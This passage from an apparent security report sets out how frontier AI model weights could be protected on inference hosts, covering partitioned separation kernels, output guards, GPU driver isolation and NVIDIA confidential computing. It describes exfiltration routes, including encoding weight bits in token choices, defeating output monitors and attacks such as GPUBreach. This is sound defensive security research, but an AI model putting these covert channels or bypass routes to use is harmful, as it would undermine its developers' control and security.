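The results don't yet extend to frontier models, because the prototype protects a model on a single chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. The example terabyte of weights would need at least 32 such chips, and Dhar and colleagues say that encrypting traffic between chips would require dedicated hardware. Their threat model excludes side channels and bugs in the operators, although a faulty operator could copy weights into an answer. They argue informally that the design is secure but don't prove it.

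*SecNPU* presents another design that separates the accelerator's protection from the host's processor. The paper evaluates the design on a simulator, so there is less evidence for it than for one running on a real chip.

### What current products lack

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the use of confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance. Companies can already buy GPUs with confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues find three gaps between commercial accelerators and what SL5 requires.

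In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on the confidential-computing mode of the host's processor. The GPU works with a driver inside a protected virtual machine on that processor, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains. This excludes the host's main operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but the processor, the driver and the virtual machine's operating system remain in it. A flaw in any of these three could expose the weights.

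Commercial products also don't claim to withstand physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this kind of protection is meant to stop hostile software, and an attack called TEE.Fail defeats some versions with a device on the memory bus. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection for the compute cores and the accelerator's memory.

The third gap is that current products have no mechanism against composition attacks.

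Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes a newer NVIDIA platform that combines processors, GPUs and the links between them into one protected system. NVIDIA lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in each rack. The protected system is much larger than a single server, but it includes the processors, so the platform appears to keep the dependence on the processor that SC-49 is meant to remove.

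A company can't add the missing features after it has bought the chips. The draft advises companies to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is in design, and to test a sample on delivery to confirm that the host can't read protected memory. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Firmware as the new trusted base

The main objection to self-protecting accelerators is that they move the trust to the accelerator's firmware, which now does a separation kernel's job of deciding who can read which memory. The draft acknowledges that an attacker who can modify this firmware can switch off the memory isolation, the attestation and the encryption. A backdoor added during manufacture could bypass all three.

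The draft requires accelerators to reject any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. This stops a hostile host from installing its own firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws. An SL5 adversary could look for one or try to steal the signing key. The firmware can also be complex. The Ascend 910A's control processor runs a small version of Linux, so although the prototype removes Linux from the trusted part of the host, it still relies on Linux in the accelerator.

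Supporters can reply that firmware is easier to defend than a host because it has a narrower job and doesn't run research tools. Attestation also lets the owner of the weights reject a firmware version with a known flaw. Dhar and colleagues needed only about 2,000 lines of new code across the firmware and supporting software, though their design still depends on the rest of the firmware. A manufacturer could also apply the methods behind INTEGRITY-178B or seL4 to the parts of the firmware that control memory.

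But only the manufacturer can decide to do that. An AI company can choose seL4 for a host, read its code and rerun its proofs, but it normally has to accept the firmware that comes with its accelerators. In the draft, an attacker who defeats the firmware inside a Weight Enclave still has to get the weights past the bandwidth cap. This second barrier would be weaker for a public service, because its cap would have to be high enough to let through the answers to all its customers.

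## Whether weight-handling code can be divided from research tools

On the example AI host, partition W does every job that involves the weights. It gets the decryption key, decrypts the file, runs the model and answers prompts. A MILS designer would split these jobs because they need different access. The design below splits them on a single host that serves the 1-terabyte model to users and to the company's researchers. It assumes that the kernel isolates partitions perfectly and can assign the accelerators and their driver to one partition.

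### Seven partitions

| Partition | Job | May send to | Plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request handling | Runs the network card and main disk, checks requests, relays encrypted data | Key release, loading, execution, logging | No |
| Key release | Proves to an outside key service which software the host is running, and receives the decryption key | Loading, request handling | No, but it holds the key |
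| Loading | Decrypts the weight file and checks that nobody has altered it | Execution | Yes |
| Execution | Runs the model on the accelerators | Guard | Yes |
| Guard | Checks and limits everything that leaves execution | Request handling, research tools, logging | No |
| Research tools | Run experiments, scoring and plotting | Request handling, logging | No |
| Logging | Stores records on its own disk | Nobody | No |

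The policy forbids any flow that the table doesn't list. As in Rushby's encryption controller, each arrow also needs a narrow reverse signal.

Only the loading and execution partitions hold plaintext weights. The loading partition can send data only to the execution partition, which can send data only to the guard. Anything computed from the weights therefore has to pass the guard before it reaches the network, a log or a researcher.

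Execution contains most of the code, so the design keeps the encryption key away from it. Loading uses the key to decrypt the weights and then erases the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, so an attacker could hide it in 16 tokens of text, and no practical limit on output would stop that.

The steps for releasing the key follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for protecting a model while it answers prompts:

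1. Key release opens an encrypted connection to the key service. Request handling carries the packets but can't read them.
2. Key release sends an attestation of the host's software, which includes a newly made public key.
3. The key service compares the attestation with its list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weight key with the public key and sends it back.
4. Key release decrypts the weight key and passes it to loading.

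An attacker could also target the key service. If it belongs to a cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could edit the access rules and decrypt a stolen weight file without touching the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements to mean that the key service must itself run inside protected hardware. They also suggest keeping the service offline when it isn't needed, which would suit this host because it needs the key only when it loads the model.

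### An inference request

1. A prompt arrives at the network card. Request handling identifies the user, checks the prompt's length and writes it to execution's port.
2. Execution runs the model and writes the answer to the guard's port, one token at a time.
3. The guard checks that each item is a valid token number, that the answer is within its length limit and that the host is within its total output rate.
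4. The guard passes the answer to request handling, which returns it to the user. The guard also sends logging a record of the answer's time and length.

These checks stop execution from sending out a raw block of memory, but they don't stop it from hiding data in an ordinary-looking answer. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a compromised server could encode bits of the weights in which one it picks.

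*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this. The server chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a fixed seed, so a trusted second server with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. The check takes less computing time than generating the answer because the second server can process the finished text all at once. But the second server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has two hosts to protect.

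Honest servers also disagree occasionally, because tiny numerical differences between machines can decide which of two almost equally good tokens is chosen. An attacker who knows the seed can confine hidden data to these near-ties. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines evidence from many answers, which exposes some of these patient attackers but not all. It concludes that monitoring can limit this channel but can't close it, and that small secrets can still leak, which is another reason to keep the key out of execution.

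### A software update and a crash

Suppose that engineers fix a flaw in a library that execution uses.

1. They build a new software image for execution on a dedicated build machine. A second team builds it from the same source code and compares the two results, which would expose a tampered build machine.
2. Two authorised people approve the image, and the key service adds its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) to its list.
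3. Request handling downloads the image and the host restarts.
4. Key release reports the hashes of the kernel, the flow policy, the guard, loading, execution and itself. The key service sends the key only if it recognises all of them.
5. Once the new version works, the key service removes the old hash.

If nobody takes the last step, an attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw that the engineers just fixed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The procedure also can't detect malicious code in the source, because both teams' builds would include it.

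Researchers can skip all of this when they change their own tools. The attestation leaves out the research partition's hash, so a new version of that partition doesn't affect the release of the key.

Crashes are harder to handle. An ordinary server can save a crashed program's memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault. If the execution partition did this, the crash dump could contain users' prompts and pieces of the weights, and an engineer might forward it to the driver's manufacturer. In the partitioned design, the kernel's health monitor instead stops execution and sends the guard a record of perhaps 1 kilobyte, containing an error code, the address of the failed instruction and the software version. The guard passes at most one record a minute to the logging partition. At that rate, an attacker who could fill every record with weights would need about 1,900 years to extract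 a terabyte. After the record is sent, the kernel erases the execution partition's memory and restarts the partition, and the loading partition decrypts the weights again.

A kilobyte often won't be enough to find the fault. The full dump would have to stay on the protected side, for example on a debugging machine inside the Weight Enclave. Engineers may also want to run execution in a debug mode that lets them inspect its memory. An attacker could use the same mode, so the key service has to refuse the key to any host with debug mode on.

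### What an attacker gains from each partition

| Partition taken | What the attacker gets | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Request handling | Prompts, answers and the encrypted weight file | The key |
| Key release | The key | The encrypted file |
| Loading | The weights, the key and the power to alter the model | A way out that avoids execution and the guard |
| Execution | The weights, the prompts and control of the answers | A fast way past the guard |
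| Guard | Answers and research results, and control over what leaves | Access to the weights |
| Research tools | Experiments and their results | Anything the guard withholds |
| Logging | Past records and the power to erase them | A way to reach other partitions |

Compromising a single partition does not let an attacker quickly copy the whole model, but compromising some pairs does. An attacker who controls execution and the guard can send out weights as fast as the network card allows, unless separate hardware limits the rate. One who controls key release and request handling gets both the key and the encrypted file. One who controls loading and execution can send out the key in one short answer and then needs only the encrypted file, perhaps from a storage server. Compromising the kernel alone gives the attacker at least as much access as any of these pairs.

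The kernel, key release, loading and the guard therefore need the closest checking. Key release, loading and the guard could be small programs, but execution can't be, because it contains the accelerator driver, a framework such as PyTorch and possibly a whole Linux system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list flaws in Linux and PyTorch among the risks inside their protected program. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers models running in confidential virtual machines, likewise excludes vulnerable inference code from the threats the hardware protects against. A careful designer would assume that an attacker will eventually control execution, and work out how much the guard would let through.

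### How much the permitted channels can carry

Suppose the host produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users combined. If the model has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The text channel can then carry up to 170,000 bits a second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one through the channel at that rate would take about 1.5 years.

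Researchers who study a model's internals often want its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a layer produces 16,384 two-byte values per token and the model processes 10,000 tokens a second, exporting all of that layer's activations requires a channel that carries 328 megabytes a second. The same channel could carry a terabyte in about 51 minutes.

Both figures are channel capacities, so they are upper limits on what an attacker could steal. To use the full 17 bits, an attacker would have to choose every token freely, and the answers would be gibberish. The attacker would also have to collect the data and avoid notice. But the activation channel has about 15,000 times the capacity of the text channel, and activations are harder to inspect. A guard can test whether text reads like language, but it has no similar test for telling activations from weights, because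 both are long lists of numbers.

The guard can limit activation exports with a quota. At 10 gigabytes a day, researchers could export one layer's activations for about 305,000 tokens daily, and a terabyte would take 100 days to send out. They could also export less data per token, since many experiments use a probe, a small formula that turns a layer's activations into one score, such as how strongly the model represents a concept. If execution computes the score and sends out only that, at 2 bytes per token, a terabyte takes about 1.6 years, roughly as long as through text.

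### Sorting research by the access it needs

| Research work | What it needs from the model | Where the researcher's code can run |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation through prompts | Answers | Outside execution |
| Fine-tuning | Gradients and changes to the weights | Training loop outside, fixed operations inside |
| Interpretability on activations | Internal values, sometimes with changes to them | Analysis outside, approved operations inside |
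| Checkpoint editing | Direct reading and writing of weights | Inside |
| Kernel development | The accelerator and weights of the right shape | Outside with dummy weights, then inside after approval |

Evaluation is the easiest case because a program that sends test questions and scores the answers needs no more access than an ordinary user does.

Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, already separates the researcher's code from the code that handles the weights. The researcher's training program runs on the researcher's own computer and calls a few fixed operations on the company's accelerators. One operation computes gradients, the directions in which to adjust the weights, from the researcher's data. Others apply the adjustment, generate text or save the model's state. A commenter on the 2025 LessWrong post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI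 control* pointed out that this helps security because users can't run arbitrary code on the machine with the weights.

Some researchers want to write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes. According to the documentation of Fireworks AI, another provider, the accelerators then send out the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, and the researcher's program sends gradients back across the boundary. If each value takes 4 bytes, this channel could carry a terabyte in about 290 days at 10,000 tokens a second, which is faster than text but still slow.

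Tinker also lets customers download the weights of a model they have trained, which the guard would have to block. The division protects only the secrecy of the weights. Hostile research code could still damage a model by training it on bad data, so the loading code should keep the original and treat every fine-tuned version as a separate model.

For interpretability, the closest existing tool is NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool and the research service that runs its experiments. A researcher writes an experiment locally, and NNsight turns it into an intervention graph, a list of operations to perform while the model runs. The service then carries out those operations on its own machines. A guard could accept only graphs made of approved operations. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that this could work because most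 experiments need only a few simple operations.

The interface would need tighter limits than NNsight has today. According to NDIF, NNsight gives researchers access to the model's parameters as well as its activations, and a company that wants to keep its weights secret would have to remove access to the parameters. Even then, a researcher could read some of the weights using only permitted operations. Suppose that part of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *M*. If a researcher may replace *x* with a list that has a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, the output *Mx* is exactly column *i* of *M*. Replaying the experiment on a trusted server wouldn't reveal anything wrong, because the host did what the researcher asked. The guard would have to restrict such replacements or rely on its quota.

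The draft SL5 standard puts all mechanistic interpretability inside the Weight Enclave, which avoids this problem at the boundary but brings the researchers' code close to the weights. Running approved operations inside the enclave and analysis outside it would let researchers change most of their code freely. This arrangement suits experiments with small results better than those that search raw activations from billions of tokens.

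Checkpoint editing covers jobs such as averaging two versions of a model or storing its weights at lower precision. Programs that do these jobs have to read and write the weights directly. A company could offer the common edits as fixed commands, so that a researcher sends a short instruction and receives only test results. A new kind of edit would need new approved code.

Engineers who write accelerator kernels can do most of their work on another machine with random numbers in place of the weights, because the time a matrix multiplication takes depends mainly on the size of the matrix. They would still need the real model to check for rounding errors and to test designs in which the data determines which parts of the model run.

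### Research code that changes every day

On an aircraft, the partitions and the messages between them can stay the same for years, but AI researchers may rewrite an experiment several times a day. They could not work at that pace if every change had to be checked as rigorously as avionics software.

Defenders of MILS can answer that only the trusted parts need this treatment. People can freely install and delete programs in the research partition because the security argument does not depend on what runs there. The execution code can also change, with the approval steps described above, because the guard limits what leaves even if the new code is hostile.

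Industry is working on similar arrangements. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, presented a way to update less critical software without disturbing certified functions on the same hardware. ABB needs this partly because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires timely updates. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney presented Carrels, a prototype that starts, removes and moves small isolated applications on seL4 while the system runs.

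This reply works as long as the guard and the flow policy stay the same, but research creates reasons to change both. A new interpretability method may need a kind of data that the guard doesn't recognise. A faster host also increases the capacity of the permitted channels without any change to the rules. At 100,000 tokens a second, the text channel could carry a terabyte in under two months, unless the guard limits the total rate and makes users wait. The company would then have to choose between slower research and a weaker guard, probably under deadline pressure.

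### The closest published designs

Nobody has published a working host with all seven partitions and a large model. Three projects come close to different parts of it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper proposes the broadest design. A protected program loads and runs the model, while ordinary programs on the host handle requests. The protected program doesn't depend on a particular model, so one version might serve many models without frequent changes. The paper also recommends starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries that the program needs. But it offers only design principles, with no prototype or measurements. It also excludes training, fine-tuning and interpretability, so it doesn't address the division between weight-handling code and research tools.

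A project at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC is building the small part of the design. Weidinger (2025), in *Improving Confidential Computing with seL4*, notes that a confidential virtual machine usually contains a complete Linux system, so a lot of code can still read the secrets inside it. The project replaces Linux with seL4, on AMD processors that encrypt the virtual machine's memory. In 2025 it could run a "Hello World" program, without attestation. By the 2026 summit the team had replaced the virtual machine's large firmware and bootloader with a minimal one and was adding attestation. Weidinger has reported no performance figures. The project also changes how seL4 handles page tables and exceptions, so the existing x86 proof doesn't automatically cover the modified kernel. Weidinger suggests several uses, including key storage, which would suit the key-release partition,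 but running a model isn't among them.

The third project did run a language model. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of about 10,000 lines of Rust that runs beneath all other software and divides a computer into isolated domains. Each domain can divide its own resources further, and the monitor produces a signed report of which memory a domain shares and which it holds alone. In the test, a cloud provider's system hosted a user's virtual machine, which contained a protected domain running a Llama 3.2 model. The domain decrypted the weights in its own memory, had no access to files or the network, and could exchange data only with the user's virtual machine.

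The model ran about 2% slower than on ordinary Linux and about ten times as fast as in an older kind of Intel enclave. This suggests that the boundaries themselves need not slow a model much. But the model ran on ordinary processor cores and used only about 4 gigabytes of memory, and Ghosn and colleagues leave secure access to GPUs for future work. The monitor doesn't specifically address side channels, apart from clearing some processor state when it switches domains.

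Their arrangement protects the user's prompts better than the model's weights. The user's virtual machine surrounds the model and stops it from leaking prompts to the cloud provider, but nothing checks whether the model's software is leaking weights to the user, so the model's owner has to trust that software. An AI company could put its own guard in the surrounding virtual machine, which would bring Tyche close to the seven-partition design, but Ghosn and colleagues didn't test this.

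### What would settle the question

Before building anything, a company could take a year of changes to its research code and count how many would have required new code in execution, a new kind of data through the guard or a new permitted path in the flow policy. If the guard and the policy would have changed only a few times, people could review each change carefully. If they would have changed every week, the guard would be one more fast-changing program, and the reply to the objection would fail. The company could also use the same records to check how many bytes each experiment needed from the model, and so whether a quota of a few gigabytes a day is realistic.

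In the next test, researchers would use a host with real accelerators and a large model for several months. The company would measure how much slower their work became and how often they asked for exceptions. An outside team, given full control of the research tools and execution, would then try to get a planted secret past the guard. The team should try secrets of several sizes, from a 256-bit key to many gigabytes, because a guard that stops the theft of a whole model may still let a key through.

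## Whether GPUs and their drivers fit inside partitions

The seven-partition host needs a kernel that can assign the accelerators and their driver to the execution partition and confine them there. None of the certificates and proofs described so far covers this. A network card is fairly easy to assign because it mostly moves data. An accelerator is more like a second computer inside the host, with its own memory, processors and system software, and it holds the weights.

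### Why an accelerator is hard to place

The kernel has to control traffic in both directions between an accelerator and the rest of the host. The driver reaches the accelerator through windows in the processor's address space, called BARs (base address registers). On an NVIDIA GPU, one window leads to the control registers and another to the GPU's memory. The kernel can use ordinary page tables to map both windows into a single partition. In the other direction, the accelerator uses DMA to fetch commands and data from the host's memory, and the IOMMU limits which pages it can reach.

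Neither mechanism controls what happens inside the GPU. A GPU has its own page tables, which separate different programs' data in GPU memory, and the driver normally manages them. Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) point out in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* that an attacker who controls the driver can map a victim's GPU memory into the attacker's own program. The IOMMU can't stop this because the data never leaves the card.

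The GPU's firmware is a further difficulty. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a processor inside the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP), takes over setup and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so one update can replace privileged code on both the host and the GPU. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) says the GSP has full access to everything in the GPU, including its memory.

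A GPU driver is too large to check by hand. Wu and colleagues report that AMD's driver had 1.79 million lines in a 2020 version of Linux. By 2026 it was more than three times as large. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but it distributes the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that runs inside each program only as compiled files. Vendors write this software for mainstream operating systems, so a partition that uses it will usually contain a complete Linux system, whatever kernel runs underneath.

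### Giving one partition the whole device

The simplest option is to put the driver, the framework and every accelerator in one partition. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for phones and similar devices, built to stop the owner's operating system from copying a neural network that an app runs on the device.

ASGARD extends a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor in which a small trusted part controls memory and the rest has no special privileges. It works roughly like this:

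1. The trusted part starts a protected virtual machine and takes its memory away from the main operating system.
2. It assigns the neural accelerator to that virtual machine and sets the IOMMU so that the accelerator can reach the machine's memory.
3. The virtual machine runs the manufacturer's unmodified driver and loads the network.
4. Other software sends inputs and receives results, but can't read the virtual machine's memory.

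The design assumes that the accelerator has a reset function that returns it to a known state. Without one, data or altered settings could remain on the device when it moves to another owner.

Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD on a Rockchip RK3588S, a commodity chip with a built-in accelerator. Protection added almost nothing to the running time. Most of the potential slowdown came from interruptions, because the accelerator stops whenever it reaches an operation it doesn't support, and the main operating system has to handle each interrupt. Moon and colleagues regrouped the operations of one small image-recognition network, which cut its exits from the protected machine from 13 to 2. The network then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version.

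The trusted code still includes the small hypervisor with its IOMMU driver, the chip's most privileged firmware, and everything in the protected virtual machine. Moon and colleagues shrank the virtual machine's image to about 17 megabytes, but it contains the proprietary driver.

This result only partly applies to an AI host. An accelerator built into a phone chip normally keeps the weights in main memory, so the IOMMU and page tables control access to them directly. A data-centre GPU keeps the weights in its own memory, where their secrecy also depends on the GPU's firmware and the driver.

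Moving the driver into a partition separate from PyTorch would contain a crash in either one but do little for secrecy, because a driver that controls the GPU's page tables can read the weights wherever PyTorch runs. The useful boundary is around both, with the guard at the exit.

GPUBreach, an attack published in April 2026, shows why the IOMMU isn't enough on its own. It uses Rowhammer to flip bits in a GPU's memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), an ordinary program can corrupt the GPU's page tables this way and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. It can then exploit flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU doesn't block the attack because the driver has to accept data from the GPU, and the attack uses that permitted path. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports the demonstration on an RTX A6000, a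 workstation card that uses a different type of memory from the H100.

A driver takeover of this kind gives the attacker the whole machine on an ordinary Linux host, but on the partitioned host the attacker would get only the execution partition and would still have to pass the guard. This containment is the best argument for assigning the device to a partition even though nobody can verify the driver.

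AI servers often let a network card read GPU memory directly, which avoids copying the data through the host's memory. On the seven-partition host, the request-handling partition controls that card, so direct reads would let weights bypass the guard. A switch on the PCIe bus, which connects the devices, can also route a request from one device to another without sending it through the IOMMU. The kernel therefore has to control the switch settings too.

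### Sharing a driver or slicing the chip

Some hosts run several programs on one GPU. A server partition could hold the driver and accept work from client partitions. The IOMMU would confine the GPU to the server's memory and the buffers it shares with clients, but it normally applies one set of tables to the whole device, so it can't separate the clients from each other. The driver and the GPU's page tables would have to do that. If execution and the research tools were both clients, the flow policy between them would depend on millions of lines of driver code.

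Wu and colleagues compare the overhead of older research designs. They list 26% for HIX, which puts the driver in a protected enclave and requires a modified processor. They list twofold overhead for TrustedPath, which moves the driver out of the operating system and uses a hypervisor to isolate its channel to the device. The trusted code in either design can reach 2 million lines, depending on the driver. The designs ran on different hardware with different tests, so the overhead figures show only rough magnitudes.

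NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware of some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units and a fixed share of memory and cache. If the GPU presents each instance as a separate virtual device, the IOMMU can apply different tables to each. The GPU's hardware and the software that sets up the instances must still be trusted.

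MIG's division of a GPU resembles a separation kernel's fixed allocation, but it isn't complete. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhang and colleagues' 2023 attack on MIG's isolation among the known flaws in NVIDIA hardware. The instances shared a cache of recent address translations, and programs in different instances could use it to signal to each other.

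Fixed slices can also waste capacity when one program is idle and another is busy. Mavridis, Chazapis and Bilas (2024) write that existing ways of running programs side by side on a GPU either don't contain faulty memory accesses or require fixed slices. Their alternative, Guardian, adds bounds checks to GPU programs' memory accesses so that the programs can share a chip without fixed slices. The trusted part of the system then includes whatever inserts the checks.

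Neither approach suits the example model very well, because a terabyte of weights fills many whole GPUs and leaves little to slice. Research tools that need a GPU but not the weights could have a separate GPU assigned to their partition. Slicing is more useful for small models and for testing accelerator code on dummy weights.

### A small monitor that checks the driver

Another approach leaves the driver untrusted and puts a much smaller program between it and the hardware. Wu and colleagues' GEVisor is a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines of code that runs beneath the operating system. The program that uses the GPU runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected region of memory that the operating system can't read.

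A program normally communicates with a GPU through a message buffer, which carries data, and a command buffer. With GEVisor, the ordinary driver still creates both buffers and sets up the program's workspace on the GPU. GEVisor then changes the processor's second set of page tables so that only the enclave can reach the buffers, and it prevents the driver from mapping the enclave's GPU memory into another program's workspace. As a result, the driver can't read the data, though it can still deny service.

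A host would still need the IOMMU to keep a compromised network card out of the buffers. GEVisor also saves time by leaving PCIe traffic unencrypted, and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

Wu and colleagues verified the design with the proof tool Dafny and the implementation with CBMC, which checks C code for violations of stated properties. They applied noninterference to the protection of the buffers, as the seL4 researchers did to partitions. On an Intel machine with an NVIDIA GPU from the 2016 Pascal generation, overhead averaged 13.1% for deep learning and 18% for a set of general GPU benchmarks. The processor, the GPU's firmware and the host's firmware remain trusted.

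*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), built for an AMD gaming card, goes further by checking the programs that run on the GPU. Before a program starts, a validator reads its compiled code and works out which addresses each memory instruction can reach. It rejects a program that could access memory outside its permitted regions. If the validator can't decide, developers can add a check that runs with the program. Checking code before it runs works better for GPU programs than for ordinary software because GPU programs tend to access memory in regular patterns. The validator needed no added checks for two neural networks, ResNet18 and the language model BERT.

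Honeycomb enforces its validation results with two monitors. One runs inside the application's encrypted virtual machine and launches only validated programs. The other runs beneath the Linux system that contains the GPU driver, tracks the owner of each page of GPU memory, and stops the driver from giving one application's private page to another. Honeycomb also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, so a device that reads the transfer buffers gets only ciphertext.

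Mai and colleagues report a trusted base 18 times smaller than that of a comparable Linux system and an overhead of about 2% for BERT and a small GPT model. They didn't prove the validator correct or test a model that spans several GPUs, and their threat model excludes side channels.

A validator of this kind could help interpretability research. A company could let researchers write their own GPU programs and have the validator confirm that each one reads only the activations, never the region with the weights. The programs' output would still have to go through the guard.

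A design can also leave the driver out of the protected system. Park and Lin (2023) have a cloud service run the GPU's software while the real GPU sits in a protected region of the user's device. The service records every interaction between the two, and the device later replays the recording without the driver. Moon and colleagues object that a system like this can only repeat recorded tasks. Such a system could suit a company that serves one model for months, but not its researchers.

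*ShadowScope* (2025) monitors GPU programs as they run by comparing their side-channel signals with reference patterns from known good runs. It detected four types of attack, with a detection rate of up to 100%, and a version with added hardware slowed programs by 4.6%. Such monitoring may reveal an attack in progress, but it doesn't enforce a boundary as GEVisor and Honeycomb do.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

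NVIDIA has built isolation into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It publishes only an outline of how the isolation works, so Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the rest. They modified the open parts of the driver to log its activity, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's processor encrypts. The attacker in NVIDIA's threat model controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, can record or alter traffic on the PCIe bus, and can try to install different firmware on the GPU. Startup has four main parts:

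1. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before the firmware runs.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU closes most of its control registers to the host and blocks all direct access to a protected region of its memory.
4. The virtual machine requests an attestation report. It checks that the signature leads back to a key in a genuine NVIDIA chip, and compares up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings with values that NVIDIA publishes.

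*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protected region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Access controls, rather than encryption, protect the data inside it, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to read the memory. On 80-gigabyte GPUs, the example model would need at least 14 protected regions. The platform that Gu and colleagues tested could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, although newer software supports several.

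The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, and the host can't read the GPU's protected memory, so data travels through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data, a copy engine on the GPU fetches it by DMA, and the GPU decrypts it inside protected memory. Once one of the GPU's compute units has used protected memory, the hardware blocks that unit from unprotected memory, so a GPU program can't write the weights directly into the staging buffer.

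Gu and colleagues tested the barriers from the attacker's side. They read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window in steps of four bytes. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do. The researchers then examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Data path | What they found |
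|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted, but queue information readable. A hostile host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents encrypted, but timing can reveal the size of a large transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but the host can tell when a fault occurs |
| Shared processor and GPU address space | Most data protected. Queue pointers used during setup are exposed, though signatures may stop altered commands |
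| Erasing freed memory | Commands signed but readable. The host can tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown because the software is closed |

None of the confirmed weaknesses gives an attacker the weights, but they expose information about what the GPU is doing and in some cases let an attacker interfere with it. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too.

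The unknown in the last row matters most here because weights reach the GPU as CUDA data. The researchers saw CUDA's software obtain the keys for encrypted copying. That is good evidence that it encrypts the weights, but they describe their account of this path as speculation. An AI company that wanted to rely on this path for SL5 would need NVIDIA's source code.

The trusted base still includes everything in the confidential virtual machine, which has full authority to configure the GPU. In terms of the seven partitions, NVIDIA's design protects the execution partition from the host but doesn't shrink it.

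It also doesn't control where code in the virtual machine sends its output, so malicious code can write weights to any memory that the machine shares with the host. A separation kernel could add that control by ensuring that data in the shared memory can go only to the guard. The kernel would then limit where compromised code could send the weights, and the weights would still be encrypted in the host's memory if the kernel itself were compromised.

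The staging buffer may eventually disappear. Processor makers are adding trusted I/O, which lets an attested GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, with the IOMMU enforcing the mapping. Linux gained initial support in February 2026. NVIDIA's release notes from about that time still listed only staging-buffer transfers for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

### The separation kernel inside the GPU

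NVIDIA already uses a separation kernel, but inside its chips rather than on the host. Since 2016 it has been replacing the small control processors in its products with its own designs based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Each chip contains 10 to 40 of these cores, which handle jobs such as power management, video and security. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, by NVIDIA engineers Zabrocki and Mitic (2025), reports that the company passed a billion shipped cores in 2024 and wrote a separation kernel for them. That figure counts individual cores, many of which share a chip, not products or running kernels.

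The kernel divides a core's software into partitions that engineers can verify separately. RISC-V International gives the example of a program certified to the car industry's strictest safety level running next to an uncertified one. When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has a matching partition on the GSP, and the kernel keeps these partitions apart. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a report on a conference talk by the same engineers, traces the design to MILS and says each partition has its own signed configuration.

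NVIDIA writes some of this code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. Programmers add contracts to each routine, much as Amazon's engineers did for the Nitro Isolation Engine. SPARK's tools then try to prove that no input can cause a numeric overflow, a read outside an array or a similar failure. Programmers can also use contracts to prove that a routine meets its specification, but this takes more work.

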